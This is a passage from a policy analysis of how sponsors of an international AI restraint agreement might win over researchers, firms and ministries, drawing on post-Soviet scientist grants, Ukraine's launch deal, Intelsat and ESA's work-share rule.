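Exposure is the hardest part to measure. Almost every country except the United States and China depends on foreign chips and models, so dependence alone varies too little to explain much. The chance of losing access varies more. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Germany and the Netherlands, would be able to buy American AI chips without a national limit. Most other countries, including Switzerland,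 Poland and Singapore, would face a cap. China, Russia and other adversaries would be able to buy almost none. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

For about four months, Switzerland and Poland had a reason to worry about their chip supply that Germany and the Netherlands did not. If fear drives spending, Switzerland and Poland should have expanded their plans more. Researchers would need to exclude projects already under way, such as Apertus, the national model that Switzerland released in September 2025 but that its universities had started in 2023. Four months is also a short time in which to change a budget, and a worried government could have lobbied Washington instead of building anything.

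The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 offers a second chance to test the security explanation. Because it affected every country at once, a comparison would have to rely on how much each country's businesses and public bodies had used the models. If the security explanation is right, the countries that used them most should have expanded their AI programmes most over the following year. If the biggest increases instead came in countries with the most AI companies, regardless of how much they had used the models, the withdrawal probably served mainly as an argument for spending that the companies already wanted.

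*c* could be large even if firms had not lobbied successfully. Countries with many AI engineers can build a model more cheaply, just as countries with nuclear reactors could build a bomb more cheaply, and an impartial government might spend more for that reason. Researchers could separate skill from political influence by counting trained engineers separately from firms that depend on state contracts. South Korea has plenty of both, so studying it alone would do little to separate the two effects.

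What a government buys may show its motive better than how much it spends. A government that mainly fears being cut off by foreign suppliers should want the cheapest protection, such as stored copies of open models, spare chips and contracts with several suppliers. One that mainly serves its developers would spend more on training new models at home, even if that left the country dependent on the same foreign chips. Auditors could make this comparison one country at a time, without waiting for enough national programmes to support a reliable statistical estimate.

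## Benefits aimed at scientists and laboratories

If a government runs its AI programme mainly for the sake of its developers, the sponsors of a restraint agreement could offer something to the people who build the models. Sagan expected foreign governments to have only modest influence over a weapons programme with domestic causes, but he suggested several things they could try:

- Offer the programme's supporters other work and prestige, such as research outside weapons for scientists and peacekeeping missions, like Pakistan's, for officers.
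- Give opponents better estimates of the programme's costs and accident risks.
- Subtract the estimated budget of any suspect programme from the country's loans, an idea he took from Solingen.

New jobs and prestige win insiders' consent, because insiders lose them if the government rejects the agreement. Better estimates weaken the coalition by lowering the value the government puts on the programme. Cutting loans also weakens it, by giving the finance ministry a reason to object. If lenders cut loans by one dollar for every dollar spent on the programme, a hypothetical country that borrows $2 billion a year and spends $300 million on the programme could borrow only $1.7 billion. Each dollar spent would leave the treasury two dollars short. But lenders have to know how much the programme spends, and India's nuclear scientists hid some of their spending even from the country's Planning Commission.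 Many countries with large AI programmes also do not need such loans. Sponsors could instead reduce the computing time they offer these countries for every dollar spent on frontier training.

Paying laboratories to accept restraint can make it harder to weaken the coalition, because the grants may also keep them open, with staff who could return to their old work. Western governments faced this problem when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

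### Three programmes for Soviet weapons scientists

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they paid to keep those scientists at home and in civilian work. The payments were not in exchange for restraint by Moscow, which kept its nuclear weapons, so these programmes are only indirect evidence of how a government would respond to benefits for its scientists.

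The largest multinational effort was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), founded in 1992 and based in Moscow. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, the ISTC's members were twelve countries and the European Union. It paid for civilian research projects, and The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs* reports that the center worked with scientists at more than 700 institutes. Boeing, Bayer and Samsung were among its clients.

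American and Russian weapons laboratories also began working together directly in 1992, on projects that included computer modelling and better protection for nuclear materials. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, mentions a Russian weapons researcher who worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California on distributing LS-DYNA, a program that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The Americans treated their Russian counterparts as colleagues, a benefit that money probably could not have provided. Sagan cited this cooperation as an example of his advice.

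The US Department of Energy started a third programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994 and had spent about $309 million on it by 2007. That year the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a critical review, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). It lists 929 projects, including drafts. In 447 of them, American laboratories worked with former Soviet weapons institutes without a company, mainly to give the scientists work quickly. In most of the others, an American company shared the cost and hoped to sell the result. The products included landmine detectors, needleless injectors and a low-cost artificial leg.

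The department reported that it had supplemented the pay of 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs. At least 65 percent of each project's budget was supposed to go to the recipient country, for pay, equipment and overheads. The American laboratories could keep the rest for supervising the work.

To be paid, participants had to say whether they had weapons experience and of what kind, such as designing detonators. The institute's director and then a government ministry certified the answer. ISTC or a similar body transferred the money tax-free to each person's bank account. Congress barred payments to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, and to anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons. The department's guidance called for at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have gained relevant experience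 before 1991.

### Did grants keep scientists at home?

The best-known evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they judged the assistance programmes a success overall but found that about a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state.

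The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a talk by Ball about a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its own institutes, so the sample left out the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own assistance, and Ball's laboratory took part in similar programmes.

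Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Overall, 21 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, compared with 12 percent of those with Western grants and 25 percent of the rest. These two groups were the same size, which implies an overall figure of about 18.5 percent, so the 21 percent may reflect weighting. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go, but past weapons work made no difference.

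The gap between 12 and 25 percent may overstate the grants' effect. Scientists chose whether to apply, and those who would never work for North Korea may also have been keener to work with Americans. Funders then chose the applicants they thought best, who probably had better prospects elsewhere. Scientists living on Western grants may also have been reluctant to tell a Western-funded survey that they would consider working for Iran. Comparing grant holders with rejected applicants would account for the choice to apply, but the 25 percent figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to work for such countries than those with only Russian grants, which makes talent a less likely explanation, since Russian funders presumably picked able people too.

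*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) separates the effect of grant money from the effect of how recipients were selected. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, applicants needed at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. Scientists just above and just below this cutoff were probably very similar, apart from the grant. Ganguli found that the grant more than doubled recipients' publications and kept more of them in science, particularly outside Moscow. It reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow.

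The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the most successful scientists. This seems to have made emigration easier, perhaps because the scientists kept publishing and so remained attractive to foreign employers. Scientists who stay in their field because of a grant may therefore still leave the country. These were basic researchers, and many of those who left went to America, Israel or Western Europe, so the study does not show whether grants kept weapons experts out of Iran.

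Conditions were worse in the places Ball and Gerber could not reach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) found that more than 62 percent of employees in Russia's closed nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, and that 58 percent of the experts had taken second jobs and 14 percent wanted to work abroad.

Few Russian weapons experts seem to have acted on such wishes by selling weapons secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, according to the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). However, *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992. If sales were rare with or without grants, it is hard to tell how many the grants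 prevented.

Scientists could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Scott Parrish and Tamara Robinson (2000) warned of "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned about weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A grant that kept a scientist in Russia would not have stopped that kind of teaching.

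### Who was paid

GAO's auditors selected 207 of the Energy Department's projects and found complete payment records for 97. Of the 6,453 people on those projects, 54 percent claimed no weapons experience. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 each for those who claimed it. In 58 of the projects, the share of experienced people was below the department's 60 percent minimum. Fifteen percent of all participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed.

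The department's checks depended heavily on lists of names that later changed. One project to find useful biological compounds had 27 people in its proposal and ended up paying 152. A Ukrainian boiler project paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the list the department had approved. The department cancelled another project after its Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The Russian government would not release scientists' CVs, and ISTC could not verify what participants said about themselves.

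The job figures were unreliable too. The department relied on what companies and institutes told it, and almost a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time. It credited a project on thorium reactor fuel with 510 jobs, but another department contract had paid for more than 400 of them. By the time of the review, no more than 12 people still worked on anything related.

The department replied that most participants did have weapons experience and that GAO had relied on an unrepresentative sample. It also argued that projects needed some younger scientists, and that it had already reassessed its work in 2004 and 2006. But it accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations. GAO doubted that the department had enough time to check all the payment records before replying.

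The department was partly right about the sample. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so the 54 percent cannot be applied to all 16,770 people. Participants may also have hidden past weapons work. American officials said this had happened on one project, although GAO found that the scientists there had been free to declare it. The changing lists and the young recipients are stronger evidence of poor control because they don't depend on what participants were willing to disclose.

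Paying people without weapons experience may still help a restraint agreement, because a weapons institute's young physicists and accountants also have a stake in the institute. Managers at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO objected that this could prolong the danger by training another generation. A sponsor trying to win over the institutes would probably have gained their goodwill, but would also have kept them in business.

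Poor targeting can also be expensive. In the earlier example, the government would accept a package worth 7.6 if all of it went to insiders. Suppose instead that 35 percent of the money stays with the sponsors' own laboratories and insiders receive 60 percent of the rest. The price rises to 10, and sponsors have to spend 15.4 to deliver it, about twice the original amount.

### Assistance programmes gain insiders too

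The department extended its programme to Iraq and Libya without explicit permission from Congress, and a senior official said this was meant to keep the programme relevant. Through May 2007 it had spent about $934,000 on projects for Libya, and 97 percent of that went to American laboratories. The department said the work focused on converting weapons facilities because the Libyan government was still paying its own scientists. The department was also running 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department no longer considered in need of American help. Sagan's account of insiders who look for new uses for their work seems to fit the American laboratories too.

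By 2007, Russia no longer needed the money. A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that the American programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. Russia completed its withdrawal from ISTC in 2015. An article in WMD Junction, published while Russia was preparing to leave, linked the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. Years of grants had given many scientists a reason to want the centre to continue, but they could not persuade their government to stay. Before paying for the support of a country's AI researchers, sponsors of an AI agreement would therefore need to know whether those researchers can influence their government.

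### What could replace frontier work

An AI researcher who gave up frontier work could lose income, status and interesting problems. The Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey cared about more than pay. They liked working with foreign colleagues but disliked the growing emphasis on applied research. A well-paid job improving a ministry's chatbot might likewise replace an AI researcher's salary without making the researcher more willing to accept restraint.

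The next table compares four possible benefits. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these as part of a restraint agreement.

| Benefit | Income | Status | Interesting problems | Frontier capability preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for other research | High | Medium | Depends on the topic | Medium, because teams stay together |
| Shared computing time | Low | Medium | High | High, unless sponsors limit its use |
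| Seats in a joint research centre | High | High | High | High if the centre trains frontier models |
| Evaluation and verification work | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Low to medium |

Grants are the simplest of these benefits to arrange. A government could use them to move a whole team from general-purpose models to medical imaging or weather forecasting. The team would keep much of its skill in handling data and running large clusters of chips, though its knowledge of frontier methods would gradually go out of date. But a grant for work the laboratory would have done anyway would free the laboratory's own money for frontier research.

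Sponsors can limit computing time more precisely, for instance by keeping each allocation below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 7,000 hours to reach that point, which costs roughly $21,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A sponsor could give every research group this much, and no group could exceed the limit by itself. But a hundred groups that pooled their allocations could carry out a training run large enough for the treaty to ban. The sponsor could prevent this by keeping the chips in its own data centre, where it could see which jobs were running together.

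A position in a joint research centre would probably be the closest replacement for what a frontier researcher had lost. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals in which only a joint laboratory would be allowed to train models above a compute threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations in one proposal and 10<sup>24</sup> in another. Researchers would then have to join it to continue frontier work legally. They would also learn the newest methods, and could take them home if their country left the agreement. A joint centre that worked only on safety would spread less of this knowledge but might appeal to fewer people.

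Posts would also be scarce. A centre with 300 research posts shared equally by 30 countries would take ten people from each. They might be the country's best-known researchers, whose support ministers would notice, but hundreds of their colleagues would get nothing. If the home government chose who went, it might send loyal officials or researchers who had never opposed the agreement.

Evaluation and verification work gives researchers a reason to support a restraint agreement. Evaluators test what a model can do, and verifiers check whether laboratories are obeying the limits. Sagan observed that NPT negotiations and conferences had created officials with a personal interest in keeping that treaty alive. AI researchers who built careers as inspectors could develop a similar interest in the agreement. They might also exaggerate the dangers of AI to protect their jobs, so their findings would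 need independent review.

Evaluating AI models is difficult enough to attract good researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes evaluation as an immature science in which a small change to a model's instructions can alter the result, and no set of tests can anticipate every way that AI might cause harm. But evaluators have to get the best possible performance from a model to find out what it can do, and some of their techniques could also make models more useful to developers. The draft treaty's ban on research into more capable general-purpose models would need an exception for this work, and some laboratories would try to use that exception for ordinary development.

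### Where the comparison with weapons scientists weakens

Grants would buy much less in an AI laboratory than they did in Russia in 1993, when Soros could pay a scientist's salary for a year with $500. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Most AI researchers earn far less, especially in countries trying to catch up, but sponsors could not expect to outbid the leading companies. Grants would work better for researchers who have other reasons to stay in their home countries.

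Soviet weapons scientists lived under heavy restrictions, some in closed cities, and only a few governments wanted their weapons skills. AI researchers can often find a new employer within weeks, at home or abroad. Some would respond to a restraint agreement by moving to a country that had not signed. Their departure would weaken the domestic coalition and could make the agreement easier to ratify, but it would also strengthen a programme that the agreement did not control. If they moved to a frontier laboratory in a sponsoring country, their home government might suspect that the sponsors had intended to recruit its best researchers from the start.

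AI skills also have far more uses than weapons-design skills. Someone who has designed a detonator has specialised knowledge that an inspector can recognise. The same machine-learning methods can train a model to forecast floods or to write malicious software, so a rule that forbids or encourages paying people with frontier skills could cover most machine-learning engineers. Chips are just as adaptable, since an operator can switch a cluster from weather forecasting to training a language model without changing the hardware.

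AI researchers would be easier to check in one respect than Russia's weapons scientists, who had worked in secret. Many AI researchers publish papers under their own names, list their employers online and release models that outsiders can test. A sponsor could therefore confirm many of their backgrounds without asking their government, although this would be harder for people who had worked only on classified projects.

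### Conditions for a grant

A sponsor would first need to fix the list of people it was paying for. It could use the staff employed on a laboratory's frontier work a year before negotiations began, so that the laboratory could not hire people just to qualify. When people left, the sponsor should approve each replacement before paying. A sponsor using this rule would have noticed the project that grew from 27 people to 152.

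Recipients would also have to stop frontier work altogether. If a researcher spent two days a week on a grant and three on a banned model, the grant would help the laboratory keep its team. The sponsor could require full-time work on the new project and check the laboratory's computing records as well as its payroll. It should also prohibit recipients from teaching frontier methods to teams outside the agreement, since Russia's experience shows that people can pass on skills without changing jobs.

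Paying researchers directly weakens the laboratory by making them less dependent on it, but its director may oppose an agreement that gives the institution nothing. Paying the laboratory could win over the director, but it could also keep the team ready to resume frontier work. Sponsors might therefore pay the staff directly and give the laboratory money only for equipment and buildings suited to its new purpose. They would have to pay on time. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes in GAO's review had waited between three months and a year for their money, and an AI researcher would probably leave after a delay that long.

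GAO criticised the Energy Department for having no plan to end its grants. A restraint agreement would need a different kind of plan, because insiders who accepted it for the money might oppose it again when the money stopped. Payments could shrink as recipients retired or found permanent work elsewhere. Sponsors could also cap the share going to their own laboratories and let an outside body decide whether the grants should continue.

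Sponsors should measure success by how many recipients have left frontier work and are still out of it several years later, not by how many people were paid. To learn how many would have left anyway, they could choose recipients at random from equally qualified applicants and compare them with those not chosen. They could instead publish a simple cutoff, as Soros did, and compare the people who just qualified with those who just missed. Sponsors might not want to leave a country's most influential researchers to chance, so they could pay those people separately and test the grants on everyone else.

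## Benefits aimed at firms and ministries

A grant can replace a researcher's salary, but the researcher's company and the ministry that supports it have other things to lose. Sponsors of an AI agreement could offer them business, ownership or a role, and there are precedents for all three in the space industry. American officials offered Ukraine's rocket makers a place in the commercial launch market while Ukraine limited its missile exports. Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, let national telecoms bodies invest in it. The European Space Agency (ESA) divides its contracts among its members' industries.

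### Ukraine's rocket makers

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited Yuzhmash, a factory in Dnipropetrovsk that had built intercontinental missiles and also made the Zenit and Tsyklon space rockets. Bertsch and Zaborsky report in *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* that its workforce fell from 52,000 in 1991 to 34,000 in early 1996, and that its move into trams had only limited success. American officials worried that the factory would sell missile technology to survive. The programme coalition did not need to persuade the government after its most prominent member, Leonid Kuchma, won the presidency in 1994. Kuchma had run Yuzhmash for about a decade, and he filled his team with people from the region.

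In May 1994 Ukraine promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In February 1996 Kuchma and the American vice president, Al Gore, signed the U.S. and Ukrainian governments' *Ukraine Launch Agreement* (1996). Its main terms were:

- Ukraine could sell five launches to geosynchronous orbit, where most large communications satellites go, before the end of 2001, or six if the market grew.
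- It could supply rockets for 11 more launches, or up to 14, through a joint venture with an American partner.
- A bid more than 15 percent below a Western competitor's could lead to special talks.
- Both governments accepted that the agreement was related to Ukraine's 1994 promise on missile exports.

At roughly $40 million a launch, the 16 to 20 launches would bring in $640–800 million. But the United States was offering only permission to compete, and satellite owners still had to choose a Ukrainian rocket. Russian companies also made about 60 percent of the Zenit's components, so much of the money would leave Ukraine. Ukraine never came close to its launch limit (Zaborsky 2000, *Economics vs. Nonproliferation*).

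The offer seems to have helped secure restraint, though less than the United States wanted. Since 1993 American policy had been to support new MTCR members only if they gave up offensive missiles, and Kuchma refused. *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* (Diamond 1998) describes a compromise in which the United States backed Ukraine's entry while Ukraine kept its Scud missiles and the right to build other short-range ones. Ukraine also ended its nuclear trade with Iran, so Turboatom, in Kharkiv, lost a $45 million turbine order. Russia then said it would build the turbine itself. Kuchma said the launch business would more than compensate for the lost trade. That may have been true for Ukraine as a whole, but the launches went to his old factory, not Turboatom.

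By 2000 Zaborsky considered Ukraine's record since the compromise irreproachable. That June, in his *Statement on Termination of the Ukraine-United States Commercial Space Launch Agreement* (2000), Clinton ended the limits on Ukrainian launches and cited the country's commitment to non-proliferation. The launches do not fully explain Ukraine's record, since the country also wanted American aid and better relations with the West.

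China and Russia received similar offers with worse results. China could launch nine satellites under a 1988 agreement and 15 under the next one, but American intelligence reported in 2000 that China had increased its help for Pakistan's missile programme. Russia cancelled a sale of rocket-engine technology to India in return for its first launch quota, but the United States later imposed sanctions on ten Russian organisations for sharing missile or nuclear technology, in most cases over Iran's missiles.

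Part of the explanation may be what each country gave up. The head of Ukraine's space agency told Bertsch and Zaborsky that missile sales posed no direct threat to Ukraine, so by holding back it mainly lost revenue that other sales could replace. China probably had strategic reasons to arm Pakistan that no launch contract could address. In Russia, the companies that earned money from American launches were apparently not the ones that helped Iran. Their American partner, Lockheed Martin, complained that the quota punished the innocent, but American officials replied that only the Russian government could control every organisation in the country. Payments to an AI company would have the same limitation if a defence ministry ran a separate laboratory.

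The joint venture, Sea Launch, converted an oil rig into a floating launch pad. Boeing owned 40 percent, the Russian company Energia 25 percent, the Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner 20 percent and the Ukrainian companies 15 percent. In Lit Daily's *Litigator of the Week* (2019), Boeing's lawyer recalls about 30 successful launches, three highly publicised failures and a bankruptcy in 2009. The partners had promised to cover part of the losses, and an American court ordered the Ukrainian companies to pay Boeing about $200 million, equal to the revenue from five Zenit launches at 1990s prices. The ownership stake that was meant to reward Ukraine's rocket makers also left them with a large debt.

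### Intelsat's shareholders

Intelsat began in 1964, when eleven countries agreed to build a single global satellite system. Each government chose a telecoms body to invest in it. Comsat, a company the US Congress had created for this purpose, took 61 percent, and Britain's Post Office took 8.4 percent. The members expected the system to cost about $200 million, so Britain's share was nearly $17 million. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each body's share depended on how much it used the satellites.

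Zervos (2017) points out in *The European space-industrial complex* that most of Intelsat's investors were national telecoms monopolies. They therefore earned money from Intelsat both as owners and as the only sellers of its services at home. A monopoly in a small country could own a tiny fraction of Intelsat and still earn a good income from reselling its links.

Owning a share of Intelsat did little to restrain its members. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid causing it significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. European telecoms bodies set up their own regional system, Eutelsat, in 1977, and the American government approved private competitors in the 1980s.

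The United States got more restraint by controlling rockets. France and West Germany built an experimental communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no rocket to launch it. The Americans agreed to launch it in 1974 on condition that it did not compete commercially with Intelsat, a joint project they wanted to protect. The two countries accepted, but the condition strengthened the French argument for a European rocket, which became Ariane, a rival to American rockets. A restraint agreement that relied heavily on denying chips could similarly strengthen the case for domestic chipmaking in the countries denied them.

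Cheaper technology and the opening of telecoms markets ended Intelsat's natural monopoly. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, the national bodies' stakes became ordinary shares, and private equity firms bought the company in 2005 for about $3 billion. Unlike the owners of Sea Launch, the national bodies still had something to sell when the original project ended.

### The European Space Agency's contract rule

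European governments paid for Ariane through ESA. The Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, explains in its *Rapport public annuel 2019* (2019) that states could join voluntarily and receive work for their industries in proportion to their investment. This is a *work share*, a portion of a joint project's contracts guaranteed to a country's firms or laboratories.

ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* defines a country's return coefficient as its share of the value of contracts, weighted by type, divided by its share of contributions. A country that pays 10 percent of the budget and wins 9 percent of the contracts by weighted value has a coefficient of 0.9. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that members typically get between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years.

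Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what the rule costs. Zervos (2018), in *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain*, explains that ESA releases only the data that all its members agree to release. He notes that in 2005 the agency issued more than 2,300 contract changes, about two for every contract or work order it placed that year. Some of these changes may reflect the difficulty of allocating work by nationality, but many must come from the uncertainty of building new spacecraft at prices fixed in advance. Critics blame the rule for delays to Ariane 6, the latest Ariane rocket. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called for abolishing the rule, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*.

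The best evidence in the rule's favour is that governments keep paying. In November 2025 they committed a record €22.3 billion (ESA, 2025). An evaluation published by the UK Space Agency found that membership gave Britain more than it could have achieved outside ESA, but the agency spends 70–75 percent of its budget on ESA and so has an interest in a favourable finding. Governments may also be responding to their own space companies, in which case their willingness to pay partly reflects those companies' influence.

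ESA is trying a looser version for new rocket companies. Firms can choose their own partners, and governments adjust their contributions afterwards to match the results. This lets the agency choose the best bid first, but a company no longer knows in advance that its country's contribution will bring it work.

ESA's contract rule held a joint project together but did not restrain members' national programmes. ESA's founding convention expects members to have such programmes, and German startups are now building rockets that could compete with Ariane. Intelsat placed only weak restraints on its members. Of the three cases, only Ukraine's launch agreement was clearly tied to a promise not to do something. Sponsors of an AI agreement could copy the benefits used in all three, but they would have to add an obligation to stop frontier work.

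### Five benefits for AI firms and ministries

The table lists five benefits that sponsors could offer. The entries are inferences from the space cases and from what AI firms sell, because no government has yet made such an offer.

| Benefit | Insiders it suits best | Main cost to sponsors | If payment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work share in a joint frontier project | Model developers and laboratories | Less choice of contractor | Teams lose work but keep their skills |
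| Equity in the project | Developers' owners and the treasury | A share of future profits | Holders keep the shares, which may lose value |
| Guaranteed model access with resale rights | Telecoms and cloud firms | Discounts and running costs | Customers lose the service unless they have local copies |
| Contracts to deploy or inspect AI systems | IT, security and testing firms | Fees and possible conflicts of interest | Sponsors lose inspectors as well |
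| A standing role for the ministry | Officials and ministers | Slower decisions | Officials lose a reason to defend the agreement |

Belfield has proposed a frontier AI project led by the United States and run jointly with allies and companies. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. Chips would appeal to governments and researchers, and a share of the project's work would give a national developer its own reason to support the deal. Sharing the work could be fairly cheap. If the project needs $100 million of testing anyway and a partner country's firm charges $110 million, the sponsors pay only $10 million extra. The larger risk is that the firm learns how to train frontier models. Sponsors could limit this risk by giving it work on data, testing or applications, although a developer that wanted to train models might consider this a demotion.

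Equity would be worth most to investors if the joint project made money. It would also give them a reason to want faster frontier development and looser limits, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Non-voting shares would reduce investors' influence but leave that incentive in place. After Sea Launch, a sensible company would also refuse to guarantee the project's debts.

Model access helps the public as well as insiders. A telecoms company could buy access wholesale and resell it with hosting and support, as Intelsat's members did with satellite links. A single licence holder might overcharge its customers, so sponsors should license several companies. Copies running inside the country would be harder to cut off than the American models withdrawn in June 2026, but sponsors could not easily stop someone from modifying the copies.

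Inspection contracts have the advantage that sponsors need the work done. If sponsors stop paying as promised, a state whose firms inspect other countries' data centres can withdraw its inspectors, so both sides lose. Those firms should not inspect their own customers or their own country.

A ministry could hold a seat on the agreement's council and distribute the computing time or model access that came with the seat. This would replace some of the budget and purpose it got from the national programme. But when Britain broke up its science ministry in July 2026, the AI fund moved elsewhere and survived. Sponsors should therefore attach the role to a task, such as allocating access, so that any ministry that takes over the task also has a reason to protect it.

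### A package for an invented state

Suppose a middle-sized country called Arden has a national AI programme worth $1,000 million to it over ten years. Its government believes the programme is worth $1,300 million, of which insiders would gain $400 million, and it counts each dollar that goes to insiders as worth an extra 50 cents. If sponsors paid in cash and all of it went to the public, Arden's price for restraint would be 1,300 + 0.5 × 400, or $1,500 million.

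The sponsors instead offer a package that costs them about $1,000 million:

- a work share, which costs $120 million more than hiring the best bidders;
- shares worth $200 million, divided equally between the national developer and the treasury;
- discounted model access, which costs $600 million to provide;
- inspection contracts, at an extra cost of $30 million;
- $50 million for the ministry to run its part of the agreement.

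The next table shows who gains. It leaves out the ministry's new role, which has no obvious price, and any safety the agreement would bring. (All of Arden's figures are invented, in millions of dollars.)

| Group | Loses with the programme | Gets from the package | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 200 | 220 | +20 |
| Telecoms company | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| University laboratory | 60 | 80 | +20 |
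| Data-centre builders and chip importers | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Everyone else, as the government sees it | 900 | 950 | +50 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,340 | +40 |

The package is worth more to Arden than it costs the sponsors, mainly because businesses and public bodies get $850 million of value from model access that is much cheaper to provide. Insiders receive $390 million, so the government values the package at 1,340 + 0.5 × 390, or $1,535 million. The government signs because this is just above its price for restraint.

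The builders and importers still object. If they had enough allies in parliament to block the deal, the government could give them the treasury's $100 million of shares, but the public would then get less than the government thinks it is giving up. Small AI companies that were counting on customers for Arden-made models may also object, because the telecoms company will now sell better foreign models at a discount. Engineers who joined the developer to build frontier AI and do not want to test someone else's may object as well. The telecoms company's gains would not matter to a defence ministry that wanted a model no foreigner could switch off.

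The bargain also depends heavily on the government trusting that it will get model access. That access provides $940 million of the package's value, including the telecoms company's profit. If the government thought there was a 10 percent chance of receiving none of that value, the package would be worth about $1,437 million to the government, and Arden would refuse. To accept, the government would need to be at least 96 percent confident of getting access.

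### Would payments create more programmes?

If sponsors pay countries to give up AI programmes, other countries may start one in order to be paid. Missile control created a similar incentive. Bertsch and Zaborsky report that by 1993 some governments were trying to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to obtain bigger missiles and better technology from its members, and that American officials feared it would become a "missile bazaar". The officials responded by setting conditions for entry. Argentina and South Africa gave up space rockets that were at an early stage. Brazil kept its programme, which was further along, and Ukraine, which had the most advanced industry of the four, also kept its short-range missiles. A government that saw these outcomes could conclude that it should build more before negotiating.

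Russia's demands also grew. In 1998 it asked for its launch quota to be raised from 16 to 25 as a condition for stricter export controls, and by 2000 it wanted the quota abolished. Its companies had a commercial reason to ask, because demand for launches had risen sharply. Nevertheless, the sponsors had taught Russia to expect benefits in return for better behaviour.

The cut-off date suggested for staff on research grants could also apply to chips and contracts, so that expanding a programme after that date would bring no extra benefits. But the cut-off would seem unfair to a country that had waited out of caution, and sponsors might abandon it if a dangerous programme appeared later.

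A better protection is to give most of the benefits to every country that accepts restraint, whether or not it has a programme. Suppose a government could start a convincing programme for $200 million and had a 30 percent chance of selling it to the sponsors for $1 billion. The expected payment of $300 million would make the attempt worthwhile. If every member received $700 million of benefits anyway, the programme could earn only $300 million more, or $90 million on average, and the government would lose money by starting it. The sponsors would have to provide benefits to many more countries, but extending model access costs less than giving cash, and members without programmes would have a reason to preserve the agreement.

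### Favoured firms and surviving capabilities

A package that named Arden's national developer as the recipient would give it an income its rivals could not compete for. Sponsors could instead reserve the work for Arden and have the country's firms bid for it every few years. The national developer would then be less certain of its reward and might fight harder against the agreement, so sponsors may have to guarantee it a share of the work for the first few years and open the rest to competition from the start. New entrants would then have a reason to support the agreement, which would help if the national developer later turned against it.

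The firm may also remain able to build what the sponsors paid it to give up. Yuzhmash kept its engineers and factory. In 2008, according to a report collected by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the head of Ukraine's space agency said that Ukraine would design a rocket engine usable in tactical missiles for an Indian company. Such a project could be legal under the MTCR's limits, but it shows how easily the same expertise could be put back to military use.

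Letting the factory collapse would also have been dangerous. Sea Launch stopped for good in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea and Yuzhmash withdrew, and Yuzhmash lost its Russian orders. By 2017 Reuters found workers there on shorter hours and with unpaid wages. A study that year suggested that engines from the plant had reached North Korea. Yuzhmash and Ukrainian officials denied it, and CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* notes that several missile experts also doubted it. Even if the claim was wrong, the episode explains why sponsors might prefer to keep a former rival in work rather than let it go bankrupt.

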